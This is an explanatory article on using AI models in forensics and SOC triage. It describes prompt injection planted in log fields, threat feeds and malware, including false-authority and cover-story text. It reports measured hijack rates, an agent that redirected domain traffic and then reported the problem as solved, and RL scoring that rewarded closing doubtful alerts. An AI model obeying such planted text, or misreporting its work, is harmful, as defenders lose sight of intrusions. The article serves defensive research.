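Digital forensics examiners, who search computers and phones for evidence that may end up in court, have a duty to make this kind of check. They trace a finding to the original file and confirm it independently. In Digital Forensics Now's *The AI Investigative Framework Interview with Heather Barnhart* (2026), Barnhart, an examiner with 24 years of experience, describes doing this with another tool, with another person, or by recreating the data. For the invented theft, an examiner could log in with a password on a test machine and check whether this produces the same kind of entry as the one at 02:19.

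The procedure matters as well as the result. *Best Practices for Computer Forensic Examination*, from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), tells examiners to confirm their legal authority first and to document any departure from standard practice. In a session at the forensics conference DFRWS, Casey, Jones and colleagues (2026) argued that examiners can't delegate their responsibility to validate results.

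SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, has applied these principles to AI in two frameworks. The one for digital forensics follows SWGDE's practices, and the one for incident response follows version 2.0 of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Barnhart led the work. SANS had released both frameworks by the time Forensic Focus' *Digital Forensics Round-Up, September 02 2026* (2026) reported on them, and it promoted them more widely in October.

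*SANS vs SKL DFIR AI Frameworks*, by Sleuth Kit Labs, describes a forensics framework that divides an investigation into identification, collection, triage, examination, validation and reporting, and rates the use of AI in each as recommended, optional or never. Triage, for example, is "AI recommended". Sleuth Kit Labs, which makes forensic software, argues that examiners also need to know which operation the AI performed, because each operation requires a different check. In one case, an AI system misread a drone's unfamiliar data format until the company gave it more data.

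In *Why AI Confidence Is Not Validation* (The Hacker News, 2026), SANS explains that if a tool attributes some browsing history to Chrome's database, the examiner knows where to look but still has to confirm the claim, even when the tool's confidence score is high. The case record should name the tool and, for a general-purpose model, give the exact version, because a trial may take place years later, when the technology has changed.

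Barnhart is also concerned about missing evidence, and says "AI can't find what doesn't exist". She gives the example of the Idaho murders, where the data had a gap, and thinks an AI system might have wrongly concluded that the suspect was not the killer.

The two frameworks differ because incident responders can accept more risk than examiners who testify in court. Responders need to find out quickly what happened, and nobody will check every detail of their work. A team could reasonably reset the `svc_backup` password after a model flags it as possibly stolen, without confirming the theft, because an unnecessary reset does little harm. But an examiner who tells a court that the intruder took the password from `settings.bak` needs to have found it in that file.

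## Instructions planted in logs: experiments and cases in the wild

An attacker can push a model towards a particular mistake by planting text in the logs it reads. The visitor who requested the settings file at 02:11, for example, could have replaced the browser's name in the user-agent string with a note to any model reading the log, claiming that the security team had approved the request. In experiments, text like this has changed models' verdicts and summaries, and agents with the right tools have carried out commands it contained. Published success rates for these attacks range from 0% to 100%, largely because the experiments use different models, tasks and instructions.

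### How the text reaches the model

An attacker can plant instructions in a log without an account or even a successful request. Cloudflare's firewall blocks a suspicious request and then logs it word for word, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*. Log fields often have plenty of room for a message. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* reports that Windows logged failed logins with 120 characters in the username and another 120 in the domain name, although the researcher had read that usernames could have at most 20.

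The text then stays in storage until somebody asks the model about that period or an alert brings up the entry. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this *passive* prompt injection in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*. Attackers can also plant text in outside threat feeds. Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* that a SIEM may look up suspicious addresses in these feeds, some of which accept reports from the public. An attacker can report an address, put the message in its description and wait for the SIEM to fetch it.

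Once the SIEM passes the entry to the model, the SOC's instructions and the attacker's text are in the same context window. The model receives both as tokens and must infer from their wording and position which to follow.

LevelBlue's researcher planted instructions in web, SSH and Windows logs, using a different model to analyze each. In the Windows example, the planted text was in the username and domain of a failed login. The model's summary listed a payroll workstation and a false address as the source, and didn't mention the change. An analyst who trusted the summary would have started by examining the wrong machine. These were single demonstrations, and the prompts contained no warning about log content, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

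Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes the same weakness in Gemini Cloud Assist, a commercial product that helps customers manage Google's cloud services. An attacker could plant instructions in a request's user-agent string, and the assistant would follow them when a user asked it to explain the log entry. The user saw the instructions only after opening additional details. Google has since fixed the flaw.

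Some attacker-controlled fields are lost or altered before they reach a real organisation's SIEM. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster presented at the hacker conference DEF CON 34 in August 2026, Seymour catalogued the fields that reach a production SIEM intact and tested which of them could steer the agents that read from it. The poster describes four possible effects: the agent misses an attack, investigates a decoy, cannot finish its analysis, or uses its tools on the attacker's behalf.

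### Which kinds of text work

*Poisoning the Watchtower* compares four kinds of planted text. The study used 200 generated log entries for each test condition, 120 of them attacks such as attempts to break into a database through a web form. Each attack entry had planted text in one attacker-controlled field. GPT-4o mini, a small model that was already old when the study appeared in May 2026, had to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response.

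A *direct override* orders the model to disregard its earlier instructions. *False authority*, which the study calls persona hijacking, is text that pretends to come from the SOC's own staff. *Imitated structure* copies the markers that would normally end a log and begin a verdict, so that the attacker's words seem to come from outside the data. The fourth kind makes an instruction look like encoded data. These are the success rates without any defence:

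| Planted text | Model labels the attack benign | Summary hides or plays down the attack | Model advises against acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| False authority | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Imitated structure | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Made to look encoded | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the first column indicate that GPT-4o mini could recognise these attacks, so the 68% for false authority comes from the planted text, not from weak detection.

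Summaries were the easiest output to manipulate, and the damage was hard to spot. When the planted text used imitated structure, the model almost never explicitly called an attack benign. Instead, it left the attack out, described it more mildly or concluded that no action was needed. A monitor that searched summaries for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these cases.

The researchers also wrote a program that predicted the model's behaviour from earlier studies of prompt injection. It predicted that direct overrides would suppress 92% of detections, but they suppressed none. Developers have probably trained newer models to resist this well-known trick. For the same reason, GPT-4o mini's results are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

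### Agents that carry out the planted command

A model that only writes text can mislead an analyst, but an agent with tools can cause damage directly. In April 2026, *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested this risk with agents that read error logs from cloud systems, diagnose faults and run commands to fix them. An attacker can often get text into such a log by entering input that causes an error, because error messages tend to repeat the input.

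Shah put 32 attacks and 10 harmless error reports into real Amazon cloud accounts and gave each of eight models five attempts at every one. The test software intercepted the commands before they could run. A *hijack* means that the first dangerous command a model issued was the planted one, word for word. The table also gives the share of attempts in which the model issued any dangerous command, for instance one that changes access rights:

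| Model | Hijacked | Any dangerous command | Any dangerous command, harmless logs | Hijacked when told not to run fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
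| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but it issued dangerous commands of its own in 19.4% of the attacks and in none of the harmless cases. The planted text therefore seems to have influenced it anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs as on attacked ones, so the attacks changed which commands it ran more than how often it ran dangerous ones. Shah identified dangerous commands with an unvalidated list of search patterns, so these rates are less certain than the hijack rates.

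Models sometimes noticed an attack without fully resisting it. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that a command was suspicious, removed the part that would have sent data to an outside address, and ran the rest, which changed a production setting. Sonnet identified planted text in 115 of 160 attempts and issued a dangerous command in 31. Text that looked like a company's own repair instructions worked better than text openly presented as an override. GPT-4o resisted one obvious attack in all five attempts but obeyed a disguised one in all five.

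The same Sonnet 4.6 model that scored zero was vulnerable in a different test. At DEF CON 34, the security company Tenet demonstrated an attack called GhostJacking on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running that model. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that the attack worked 90% of the time. In the Cloudflare version, the attacker sends a request that the firewall is certain to block, with the planted text in the user-agent string. When an engineer asks the agent to review the event, the agent changes the organisation's domain settings so that web and email traffic goes to the attacker, then reports the problem as solved.

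SecurityWeek quotes Tenet as saying the attack worked nine times out of ten. If Tenet made only ten attempts, the true rate could be between about 55% and nearly 100%, but even the lower figure is well above Shah's rate of zero. Tenet had one AI session develop attacks against another and use each refusal to find wording that the target would accept, whereas Shah's attacks were fixed in advance. That may explain part of the gap, and differences in agent software and tasks may explain some of it too.

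Tenet's agents fix software rather than investigate intrusions, but log text reaches the model the same way. The company sells protection against such attacks, so its results call for some caution. However, it also has evidence from outside the laboratory. Forkast reports that in an earlier Tenet project, more than 100 agents, some of them at a Fortune 100 company, acted on text planted in fake error reports.

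### Why the success rates disagree

Karanjai and colleagues report the highest average success rate for planted instructions. Their July 2026 test, LogInject, contains 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which include planted instructions. Three commercial models followed these instructions in 83.4% of cases on average and in up to 88.2%. The Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* reports the lowest rate, with 362 successes in 2,250 runs (16.1%) against five open models that summarised security logs.

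These averages cover different things. LogInject's average combines results for attacks with four goals: hiding activity, creating false alarms, extracting information and taking over the model's output. Some of these goals may be much easier to achieve than others. The 16.1% average combines nine test conditions. Comparisons within a single study are more useful because most of the set-up stays the same.

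The success rate of planted instructions depends heavily on the model, and ranged from 0% to 86.2% in Shah's test. It also depends on the task. With the same model and the same type of planted text, imitated structure succeeded in 17% of labels and 96% of summaries. Tools add a further kind of failure, since an agent can hand a domain to an attacker only if it can change domain settings. The definition of success can also change the result. Sonnet's rate in Shah's test is 0% under one definition and 19.4% under another.

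The wording of the analyst's own request can matter as much as any of these. Nakajima, in *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at Black Hat Asia 2026, tested agents that use Velociraptor, a tool for collecting evidence from many computers. The attacker had put planted text in a scheduled task on a Windows machine, written so that it seemed to end the data and begin a new message. The agent's job was to look for suspicious tasks. Nakajima ran 50 trials for each combination of model and request, and counted how often the agent failed to report the malicious task:

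| Request to the agent | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed steps and a strict output form | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Concise | 10% | 44% | 34% | 100% |
| Brief | 34% | 72% | 96% | 100% |
| Casual | 0% | 88% | 74% | 98% |

Nakajima credits the strict output form, but the detailed request also listed which signs of an attack to look for. Its sample answer already had "suspicious" set to true, so a model that copied the sample would have appeared to resist the attack. These trials all used a compromised machine, so they don't measure how often the same request would make an agent flag a clean one as suspicious.

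Few tests cover the newest models. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (November 2026) includes a trial in which planted instructions did not make Gemini 4 close any cases. The paper calls this a weak test because the instructions were not adapted to the model's answers. The prompt also told Gemini to treat every field as untrusted. Resistance to planted instructions doesn't protect a model from a planted cover story, because a false innocent explanation of the activity contains no instructions to resist.

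### What each defence stops

*Poisoning the Watchtower* offers the clearest comparison of defences. One marked each log field with tags and told the model that the contents were data and not instructions. Another added a filter that removed suspicious phrases. A third used the tags and warning without the filter, but restricted the output to a few fixed labels or prewritten sentences. The average success rate fell with each of them, but an attacker who knows what works will use the best attack and not an average one:

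| Defence | Average success | Best attack on labels | Best attack on summaries | Best attack on recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Data marked as untrusted | 17% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Marked and filtered | 13% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Marked, with restricted output | 12% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

Restricted output has the lowest average attack success rate, but for labels it let through about twice as many of the best attacks as marking alone. The study scored success only on malicious entries, so it didn't measure whether any defence made the model mistake more harmless entries for attacks.

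**Marking data as untrusted** works mainly against injected text that claims false authority. It adds only a few words to the prompt and cut that attack's success rate on labels from 68% to 15%. It was much less effective against text that imitates structure, which still manipulated 75% of summaries. The mark can also be lost when one agent passes data to another. In Tenet's attack on the error-tracking service Sentry, Sentry's own agent read a planted error report and repeated the attacker's suggested fix as its finding. A coding agent trusted that finding and ran the attacker's code.

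*ContextLure* (2026), a study of attacks that exploit an agent's earlier conversations, argues that knowing where information came from cannot establish permission to act on it. Even with an accurate mark, a separate rule has to determine what the agent may do.

**Input filtering** targets planted text with recognisable features. In the Watchtower experiment, adding the filter to the marks reduced the success rate of imitated structure in summaries from 75% to 27%. It made no clear difference to false authority in labels, where the success rate went from 15% to 22%, a change roughly within the margin of error.

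In Shah's test of 32 attacks, Google's filter caught none and Microsoft's caught one. ProtectAI's open-source filter also caught one, but it flagged a harmless report too. Amazon's did not inspect the results of an agent's tool calls. The filters could recognise the same text when it wasn't surrounded by a log, so a vendor's detection rate on ordinary prompts is a poor guide to how well the product will work in a SOC. Filters that check each log entry separately can also miss planted text spread over several entries, which succeeded 76.4% of the time in LogInject.

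Filtering planted text out of a log also deletes evidence. Gazani and colleagues avoid this by having the SIEM move the text into a separate field, keep the details of the event and raise an alert. The text is worth keeping because browsers do not normally send instructions to AI systems, so a planted instruction that the SOC recognises is a strong sign of an attack. The event details also include the address that sent it.

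**Restricted output** counters attacks that take over free text. Against imitated structure in summaries, it reduced the success rate from 96% with no defence to 38%. Marking the data brought the rate down to 75% by itself, so it accounts for a little over a third of that improvement. The remaining attacks succeeded because the model could still choose the wrong prewritten sentence. When the model assigned labels, false claims of authority succeeded 33% of the time against restricted output, compared with 15% against marking alone. The study suggests that when a model must pick from a short list, such a claim can be enough to tip its choice towards "benign". Prewritten sentences also can't describe an attack that their author didn't foresee, which is a serious limitation if the summary is meant to explain what happened.

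**Output checks** are a defence against planted commands. Dangerous commands have recognisable patterns even if nobody noticed the text that caused them, so Shah recommends letting an agent read freely, asking a person about any change, and blocking commands that alter access rights. Shah suggests this would have prevented most of the attacks in the test, but did not measure it.

Some designs use a model to check proposed actions. In Gazani and colleagues' design, the model reviews its own answer and confirms that the action is on an approved list. But the list includes deleting a file and doing nothing, so an action that destroyed evidence or ignored the attack could still be on it. *NetInjectBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer networks, tried a second model call that judged the proposed action without seeing the untrusted text. Defences that relied only on prompts and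 models reduced unsafe actions, but some attacks still succeeded. A second call also adds cost and delay to every decision.

**Limits on tools** can stop the attacks with the worst direct consequences. In Nakajima's set-up, giving the agent an investigator's permissions instead of an administrator's stopped the attacks that ran commands on other machines. It did not stop those that hid the malicious task or blamed a legitimate one, because they only require the agent to give a wrong answer. With these limits, a person has to carry out the repairs.

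Telling an agent not to run fixes is less effective than taking away the tools it would use to run them. With that instruction in Shah's test, seven of the eight models ran the planted command in less than 2% of attempts, but Llama still ran it in 30%. Tenet recommends human approval for every command, which works only if the person can see where the suggested command came from. Gemini Cloud Assist users would have had to open a hidden panel to see this.

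Karanjai and colleagues combined input filtering, a stricter prompt and output checks, which together reduced successful attacks by 90.4%, to a success rate of 8.4%. These figures imply a starting success rate of about 88%, so the 8.4% is probably the rate for the most vulnerable model rather than the average across models.

An 8.4% success rate is more serious when an attacker needs only one success. One planted command may be enough to take over a system, and with eight independent attempts the chance that at least one works is about 50%. Hiding an attack that left five entries, each judged separately, would take five successes, with a chance of about four in a million if the attempts were independent. Real attempts aren't independent, because wording that fools a model once will probably fool it again, so the chance of hiding all five entries is higher than that. A SOC can still make hiding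 an attack harder by having the model judge related records separately instead of summarizing them together.

### Attempts by real attackers

Malware authors have started to include instructions for the language models that examine their programs. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a program uploaded in June 2025 to VirusTotal, a file-scanning service. The program contained a direct override telling the model to report no malware. Check Point Research tested it on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither model followed the instruction. The program looked unfinished, since it set up resources it never used and printed the files it collected on the screen instead of sending them to anyone.

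SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (June 2026) describes Gaslight, a working tool for spying on Macs. It can copy browser data and stored passwords and let its operator run commands. SentinelLABS links it with high confidence to a group of attacks aligned with North Korea. The program contains 38 fake system messages, about 3,500 characters in all, that imitate the text an automated analysis system places around a file. The messages report failures such as expired credentials, a full disk and a lack of memory.

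Gaslight's messages are apparently meant to make the model stop, cut its analysis short or refuse to continue, which may be easier than inducing a false verdict. GPT-5 initially refused some of the malware tasks in SIABench without any prompting from an attacker. But SentinelLABS doesn't report testing Gaslight's messages on any model. None of the conventional scanners on VirusTotal flagged the file when SentinelLABS wrote about it, but those scanners don't follow written instructions, so this isn't evidence that the injection works. Nobody has reported that either this sample or Check Point's fooled a security team's model.

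Text inside malware also reaches a model differently from text in logs. An analyst or an automated system has to obtain the file and give it to the model as a suspicious program, and the malware's author can include thousands of characters of text. An attacker can put text in a log just by sending a request, and the entry then reaches the model automatically, among thousands of ordinary ones.

Log fields from real attacks already contain text written for a language model, but not always for the defender's model. In June 2026 the security company Sysdig recorded an attacker probing five applications with user-agent strings that presented the activity as a hacking competition. Sysdig concluded that the attacker had used this pretext to get an AI model to write the attacks, and that the wording had ended up in the requests. The wording did not affect how Sysdig's system classified the requests.

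Google found a similar level of effort when it searched public web pages for planted instructions. Most looked like experiments or pranks, and few used the more advanced methods researchers have published. Web pages are again a different channel from logs, but the finding suggests that attackers had not yet adopted those methods on a large scale.

None of these reports describes an intruder who escaped notice by writing to a log-reading model. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a successful attempt would look like a correctly closed alert. Wilson's *The Weight of Evidence*, another DEF CON 34 study, altered one piece of evidence at a time and found that a single attacker-controlled field could change a triage agent's verdict while its reasoning remained coherent. Wilson recommends monitoring silent closures first. A SOC can do part of this with an ordinary text search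 of the raw logs behind the alerts its model has closed, looking for entries that seem to address a reader.

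## A whole detection pipeline in simulation

Closing an alert hides an attack only if no other alert about the same attack reaches an analyst, so measuring how often a model hides attacks requires following each attack from its first log entry to the analysts' queue. Jérémy Canale did this for a simulated company in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*. In a simple pipeline, Gemini 4 removed about 90% of the false alarms but hid almost a third of the attacks that the detectors had found. A better design hid far fewer, but it still missed most attacks of the types that nobody had tuned its rules for.

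### How the pipeline works

The simulated company is modeled on what Google has published about its own systems. It has 200 people, 343 laptops and workstations, and 166 servers, and its 35 log sources produce about 415,000 events a day. Canale added 26 types of attack, such as one account logging in from Zurich and, 40 minutes later, from São Paulo. The simulation also includes harmless activity that resembles an attack, such as nightly backups and engineers dealing with an outage.

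In the first stage, detectors turn events into *signals*, which are too numerous to send directly to analysts. Fixed patterns alone found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false positives a day.

The second stage therefore combines the signals about each person, account or machine into a risk score between 0 and 1. A signal of strength $s$, from a rule that fires $f$ times a day, has the weight

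$$w=\frac{s}{1+f/10}$$

and raises the current risk $r$ to $1-(1-r)(1-w)$. Suppose a login from an unfamiliar address has a strength of 0.6 and its rule fires five times a day, which gives it a weight of 0.4. A large outgoing transfer with a strength of 0.9, from a rule that fires twice a day, has a weight of 0.75. If both concern `svc_backup`, its risk rises to 0.85. If the login rule fired 50 times a day, the risk would be only 0.78. The risk halves every six hours, and the software raises an alert at 0.7 if two signals agree or one is strong enough alone.

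In the third stage, a language model receives the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background such as a person's role and usual working hours. It returns a verdict, its confidence, and the events it relied on. If the verdict is "benign" and the confidence is at least 0.7, the software closes the alert.

### Closed alerts and lost attacks

Suppose the theft from `files01` sets off one alert about the server and another about `svc_backup`. If the model closes one and passes the other to an analyst, it has wrongly closed an attack alert, but the analyst can still find the theft. If it closes both, the pipeline misses the attack.

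The main test covered a day and a half with 73 attacks, of which the first two stages detected 39. They raised 114 alerts, and in 59 of these the model received at least one event from an attack:

| Third stage | False positives a day | Attack alerts closed | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |
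| Gemini 4, with severe signals bypassing it | 2.0 | 22 of 59 | 9 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 as an agent with search tools | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 of 39 |

When rare, severe signals bypassed Gemini 4, it closed one more attack alert but missed three fewer attacks. A SOC that tracked only closed alerts would have judged this setup slightly worse.

No model cited an event that was absent from the data. When Gemini 4 examined real attacks, 68% of the events it cited were part of those attacks. The models did misjudge real events, as they also did in AuditBench, though there they mostly erred towards suspicion. Canale's prompt may explain part of the difference, because it warns the model that legitimate activity often looks suspicious.

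Without background details about people and devices, the share of all attacks that reached analysts through Flash-Lite fell from 30% to 21%, and false positives did not decrease.

### Why cover stories worked better than instructions

Canale first planted fixed instructions in fields that an attacker could write, such as command lines and the reasons people give for requesting access. Some told the model to classify the activity as benign, and others imitated a tool call. To isolate their effect, the study compared each case with the same case without the planted text. Even with instructions in every such field, Flash-Lite closed only one case because of them, and Gemini 4 closed none. Flash-Lite also kept open three cases that it would otherwise have closed.

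The second test used an adaptive attacker, another copy of Flash-Lite. It wrote text for the same kinds of field, saw only the triage model's verdict, and tried again if the case stayed open. The texts that worked were cover stories. One was a file name for the attacker's program, claiming that the company's engineers had authorised a debugging session for an urgent fix. Another described an unjustified use of emergency access as routine maintenance that the security team knew about.

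The prompt tells the model to treat every field as data, but a cover story is also data, and the model still has to judge whether it is true. The prompt also lists routine engineering sessions and emergency access during outages as common harmless activity, and the successful stories described much like this. The study used only one prompt, so it can't show how much this list helped the attacker. *Poisoning the Watchtower* found a similar pattern with a much older model, which resisted direct orders but often accepted false claims of authority.

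The models closed some of these cases without any manipulation, so the percentages below exclude them:

| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 46 | 28 |
| Already closed without manipulation | 19 | 4 |
| Cases the attacker targeted | 27 | 24 |
| Closed after one attempt | 22% | 17% |
| Closed within four attempts | 37% | 17% |
| Closed within eight attempts | 56% | not tested |
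| With the policy, within four attempts | 22% | 8% |
| With the policy, within eight attempts | 30% | not tested |

The policy is a pair of fixed rules outside the model. The software may close an alert only if the model's confidence is at least 0.9 and the alert's risk is below 0.9. The policy roughly halved the attacker's success rate against both models. Without any attacker, it reduced the number of attacks Flash-Lite lost in the main test from 17 of 39 to 11, but added 4.6 false positives a day.

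Repeated attempts helped only against Flash-Lite. Gemini 4 accepted four cover stories at the first attempt and no more after that. With 24 cases, its true acceptance rate could be from about 7% to 36%. Some of the four closures may also be due more to chance than to the cover story, because Gemini 4 doesn't always give the same answer to the same input.

A real attacker would rarely learn the model's verdict, so this test is harsher than most real situations. Repeated attempts would also give a SOC many chances to notice, since more than 80% of the attacker's texts led the model to call the activity malicious. But an attacker whose first text works needs no feedback, and attackers could rehearse on a commercial model beforehand.

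Ordinary software could check some of these claims. Several successful stories included a ticket number, and a SOC can look up whether the ticket exists and covers that activity. The test's background information didn't include a list of tickets.

### Deciding in advance what the model may close

Canale's recommended pipeline uses the same policy but applies it before calling the model:

1. Rare, severe signals, such as a program trying to load code into the core of the operating system, go straight to analysts.
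2. Software combines the other signals across linked people, accounts and machines. A signal about one of them adds 40% of its weight to its neighbours. The rules feeding this stage have exceptions for activity known to be harmless.
3. Any alert with a risk of 0.9 or more goes to analysts without a model call.
4. Gemini 4 judges the remaining alerts and can close one only with a confidence of at least 0.9.

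The alert about `svc_backup`, with a risk of 0.85, would go to Gemini 4. One more signal with a weight of 0.4 would raise the risk to 0.91, and the pipeline would then handle the alert without the model.

The first test of this design used three simulated periods, which the study calls worlds. After fixing the configuration, Canale generated three more:

| | First three worlds | Three fresh worlds |
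|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 209 | 216 |
| Detected before the model | 127 | 128 |
| Detected attacks that depended on the model | 25 | 23 |
| Of these, lost by Gemini 4 | 0 | 4 |
| False positives a day without the model | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| False positives a day with Gemini 4 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

In the first three worlds, 102 of the 127 detected attacks would have reached analysts whatever Gemini 4 answered. It closed 109 alerts that contained attack events, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. This perfect result didn't generalise to the fresh worlds. Over all six worlds, Gemini 4 lost four of the 48 attacks that depended on it, or about 8%. The detectors missed 170 attacks, so in this design they caused far more failures than the model did.

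The study's measurements suggest that better detection contributed more to this improvement than the policy, which the study credits. With the improved second stage and no policy, Gemini 4 lost four of the 127 attacks, compared with 12 of 39 in the simple pipeline. Adding the policy recovered those four and added 2.5 false positives a day. Applying the policy before the model instead of afterwards changes no decisions, but it saves 19% of the calls and gets the riskiest alerts to analysts sooner.

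Spreading risk across linked accounts and machines probably explains much of the gain, because most attacks then trigger several alerts. The extra alerts also create more work for analysts. If analysts group all alerts about one account or machine within 24 hours into a single file, they open 4.3 files per detected attack, compared with 2.2 when the software doesn't spread risk.

The redundancy also protected against cover stories. Only eight of the 25 attacks that depended on the model had an alert containing text the attacker could write. The adaptive attacker targeted seven of them and hid none from the analysts. It got Gemini 4 to close an alert in two cases, but both attacks had another alert that the attacker could not influence. Seven cases is a small sample, and an attacker with a one-in-three chance of hiding each attack would still fail on all seven about once in 17 tries. Gemini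 4 originally kept the eighth attack's only alert open, but closed it when Canale ran it again without any manipulation.

### Attack types the rules had not been tuned for

Canale tuned the detection rules on 16 attack types and wrote the other ten later. In the first three worlds, the recommended pipeline detected 113 of the 128 attacks of familiar types (88%) but only 14 of the 81 attacks of new types (17%). The results in the fresh worlds were similar, at 84% and 19%. Using Gemini 4 for triage did not change the 17% rate, because a triage model can't detect an attack that never set off an alert.

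Some of the missed attacks copied whole database tables or sent unusually large amounts of data between sites. Canale added a detector that learns how much each account normally reads from a table at each hour of the day. This raised the share of all attacks detected in the first three worlds from 61% to 69% without adding false positives. However, knowing which attacks the pipeline had missed makes it much easier to design a detector for them, so the improvement is weak evidence of how well the pipeline would detect the next unfamiliar type.

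### Reinforcement learning and unseen attacks

An organisation that can't send its logs to an outside provider might run a small model on its own computers. Canale trained one such model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, in two steps. The first was supervised training on alerts paired with correct answers. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote eight answers to each alert, the answers were scored automatically, and the model was trained to make the better-scoring ones more likely.

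Training excluded the ten newer attack types to test generalisation, and four of these appeared in the test alerts. After one round of supervised training, the model wrongly closed 36% of 83 alerts about these unseen types. After reinforcement learning, it wrongly closed 43% to 86% of them across six runs with various settings. Wrong closures of alerts about familiar attacks also rose, from 11% to between 14% and 34%. A second round of supervised training reduced wrong closures to 13% for unseen types and 2% for familiar ones.

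Canale's hypothesis is that the scoring rewarded the model for closing doubtful alerts. Leaving aside smaller adjustments for citing the right events, the scores were:

| Model's answer | If the alert is an attack | If the alert is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Benign (closes the alert) | −1 | +1 |
| Needs review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Malicious | +1 | −0.5 |

If the probability of an attack is $p$, closing the alert earns $(1-p)-p=1-2p$ on average, while asking for a review earns $0.5p$. Closing therefore pays better whenever

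$$1-2p>0.5p,\quad\text{or}\quad p<0.4$$

Under these scores, a model that thinks an alert has a 35% chance of being an attack should close it. Asking for a review is the best answer only when $p$ is between 0.4 and 0.5. Under the hypothesis, the model also assigns the lowest probabilities to attacks of types it has never seen, so it closes those most often.

The results are consistent with this but don't establish it. The models' stated confidence doesn't reveal $p$, because it is 0.9 in every answer, a number copied from their training examples. Canale also raised the penalty for closing an attack from 1 to 5. Wrong closures of unseen attack types fell from 57% to 43% in one run but rose from 68% to 70% in another. The training method may have weakened the effect of the change, because it rescales the scores within each group of eight answers. If seven answers request a review and one closes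 the alert, the closure receives the same rescaled score with either penalty.

The evidence on unseen attack types is also narrow, since 56 of the 83 alerts concerned a single type, unjustified use of emergency access. When training included every attack type, reinforcement learning reduced wrong closures from 27% to 16%, although this result comes from a single run.

Reinforcement learning also helped on real data. Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, trained a larger model on 388,336 alerts that analysts at the security company CrowdStrike had labelled. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on validation data from 81.7% to 87.7%. A second model used the first one's reasoning to estimate the chance that the verdict was right. Canale also recommends calculating confidence outside the model's own answer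 but didn't test it.

However, confidence estimates can become outdated. Khanna and colleagues chose a threshold at which 98.0% of automatic closures were correct. On data from the following week, only 90.8% were correct, which means that about one in 11 closed alerts was malicious, up from one in 50.

### What automatic containment costs

A system could also act on a model's verdicts, for example by cutting a suspicious account or machine off from the network. Canale simulated this with the 73 attacks from the main test. In one version, a person reviewed every alert. In the other, the system isolated the account or machine if the model labeled the alert "malicious" with a confidence of at least 0.8, closed the alert if the label was "benign", and left all other alerts to a person.

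| | A person reviews every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to containment | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Reviews a day | 76 | 6 |

Automatic containment was about three times as fast but stopped roughly half as many attacks, partly because the model had closed some of them. The median containment times cover different sets of attacks, so the automatic system may have contained mainly the easy ones.

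Two of the pipeline's 16 actions a day targeted harmless activity that resembled an attack. Such a mistake could cut off an engineer's access while they are fixing an outage. Raising the confidence threshold to 0.95 reduced these mistakes only to 1.3 a day. Canale recommends automatic action only when confidence is high and a mistake would do little damage.

### How far the simulation resembles a real company

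Every system in the simulated company records its activity, and in the standard set-up every log entry carries the identifiers needed to connect it with others. When Canale removed the logs of running programs and internal network traffic, the simple combination of signals detected 28% of attacks, down from 72%. Few organisations have logs as complete as those in the standard set-up, so the detection rates are best regarded as upper limits.

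The simulated company also has only 200 people but suffers about 49 attacks a day. Analysts using the recommended pipeline open about 91 files a day, and fewer than five contain no attack. In a real company with a few attacks a year, nearly every file would be a false alarm. With ten times the people and traffic, one of the better pipelines found 32% of the attacks, down from 62%, within a limit of ten false positives a day.

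The detectors did much worse on real records. Canale ran them on 58 days of logins from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which included attacks by a team hired to test its defences. Within a limit of 100 false positives a day, only one alert pointed to the intruders, and its evidence covered 19 of the 169 attack cases. The records contain only logins, so the software had no other logs to connect them to. The test is therefore unfair to a design that depends on such connections, but it is the study's only test on logs from a real organisation's network.

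One person designed the attacks, the detectors and the scoring, and the small model's training and test data came from the same simulator. An independent team might have invented attacks that suit the pipeline less well. Canale has published the code and result files, so others can test the pipeline with their own attacks.

### Comparable studies

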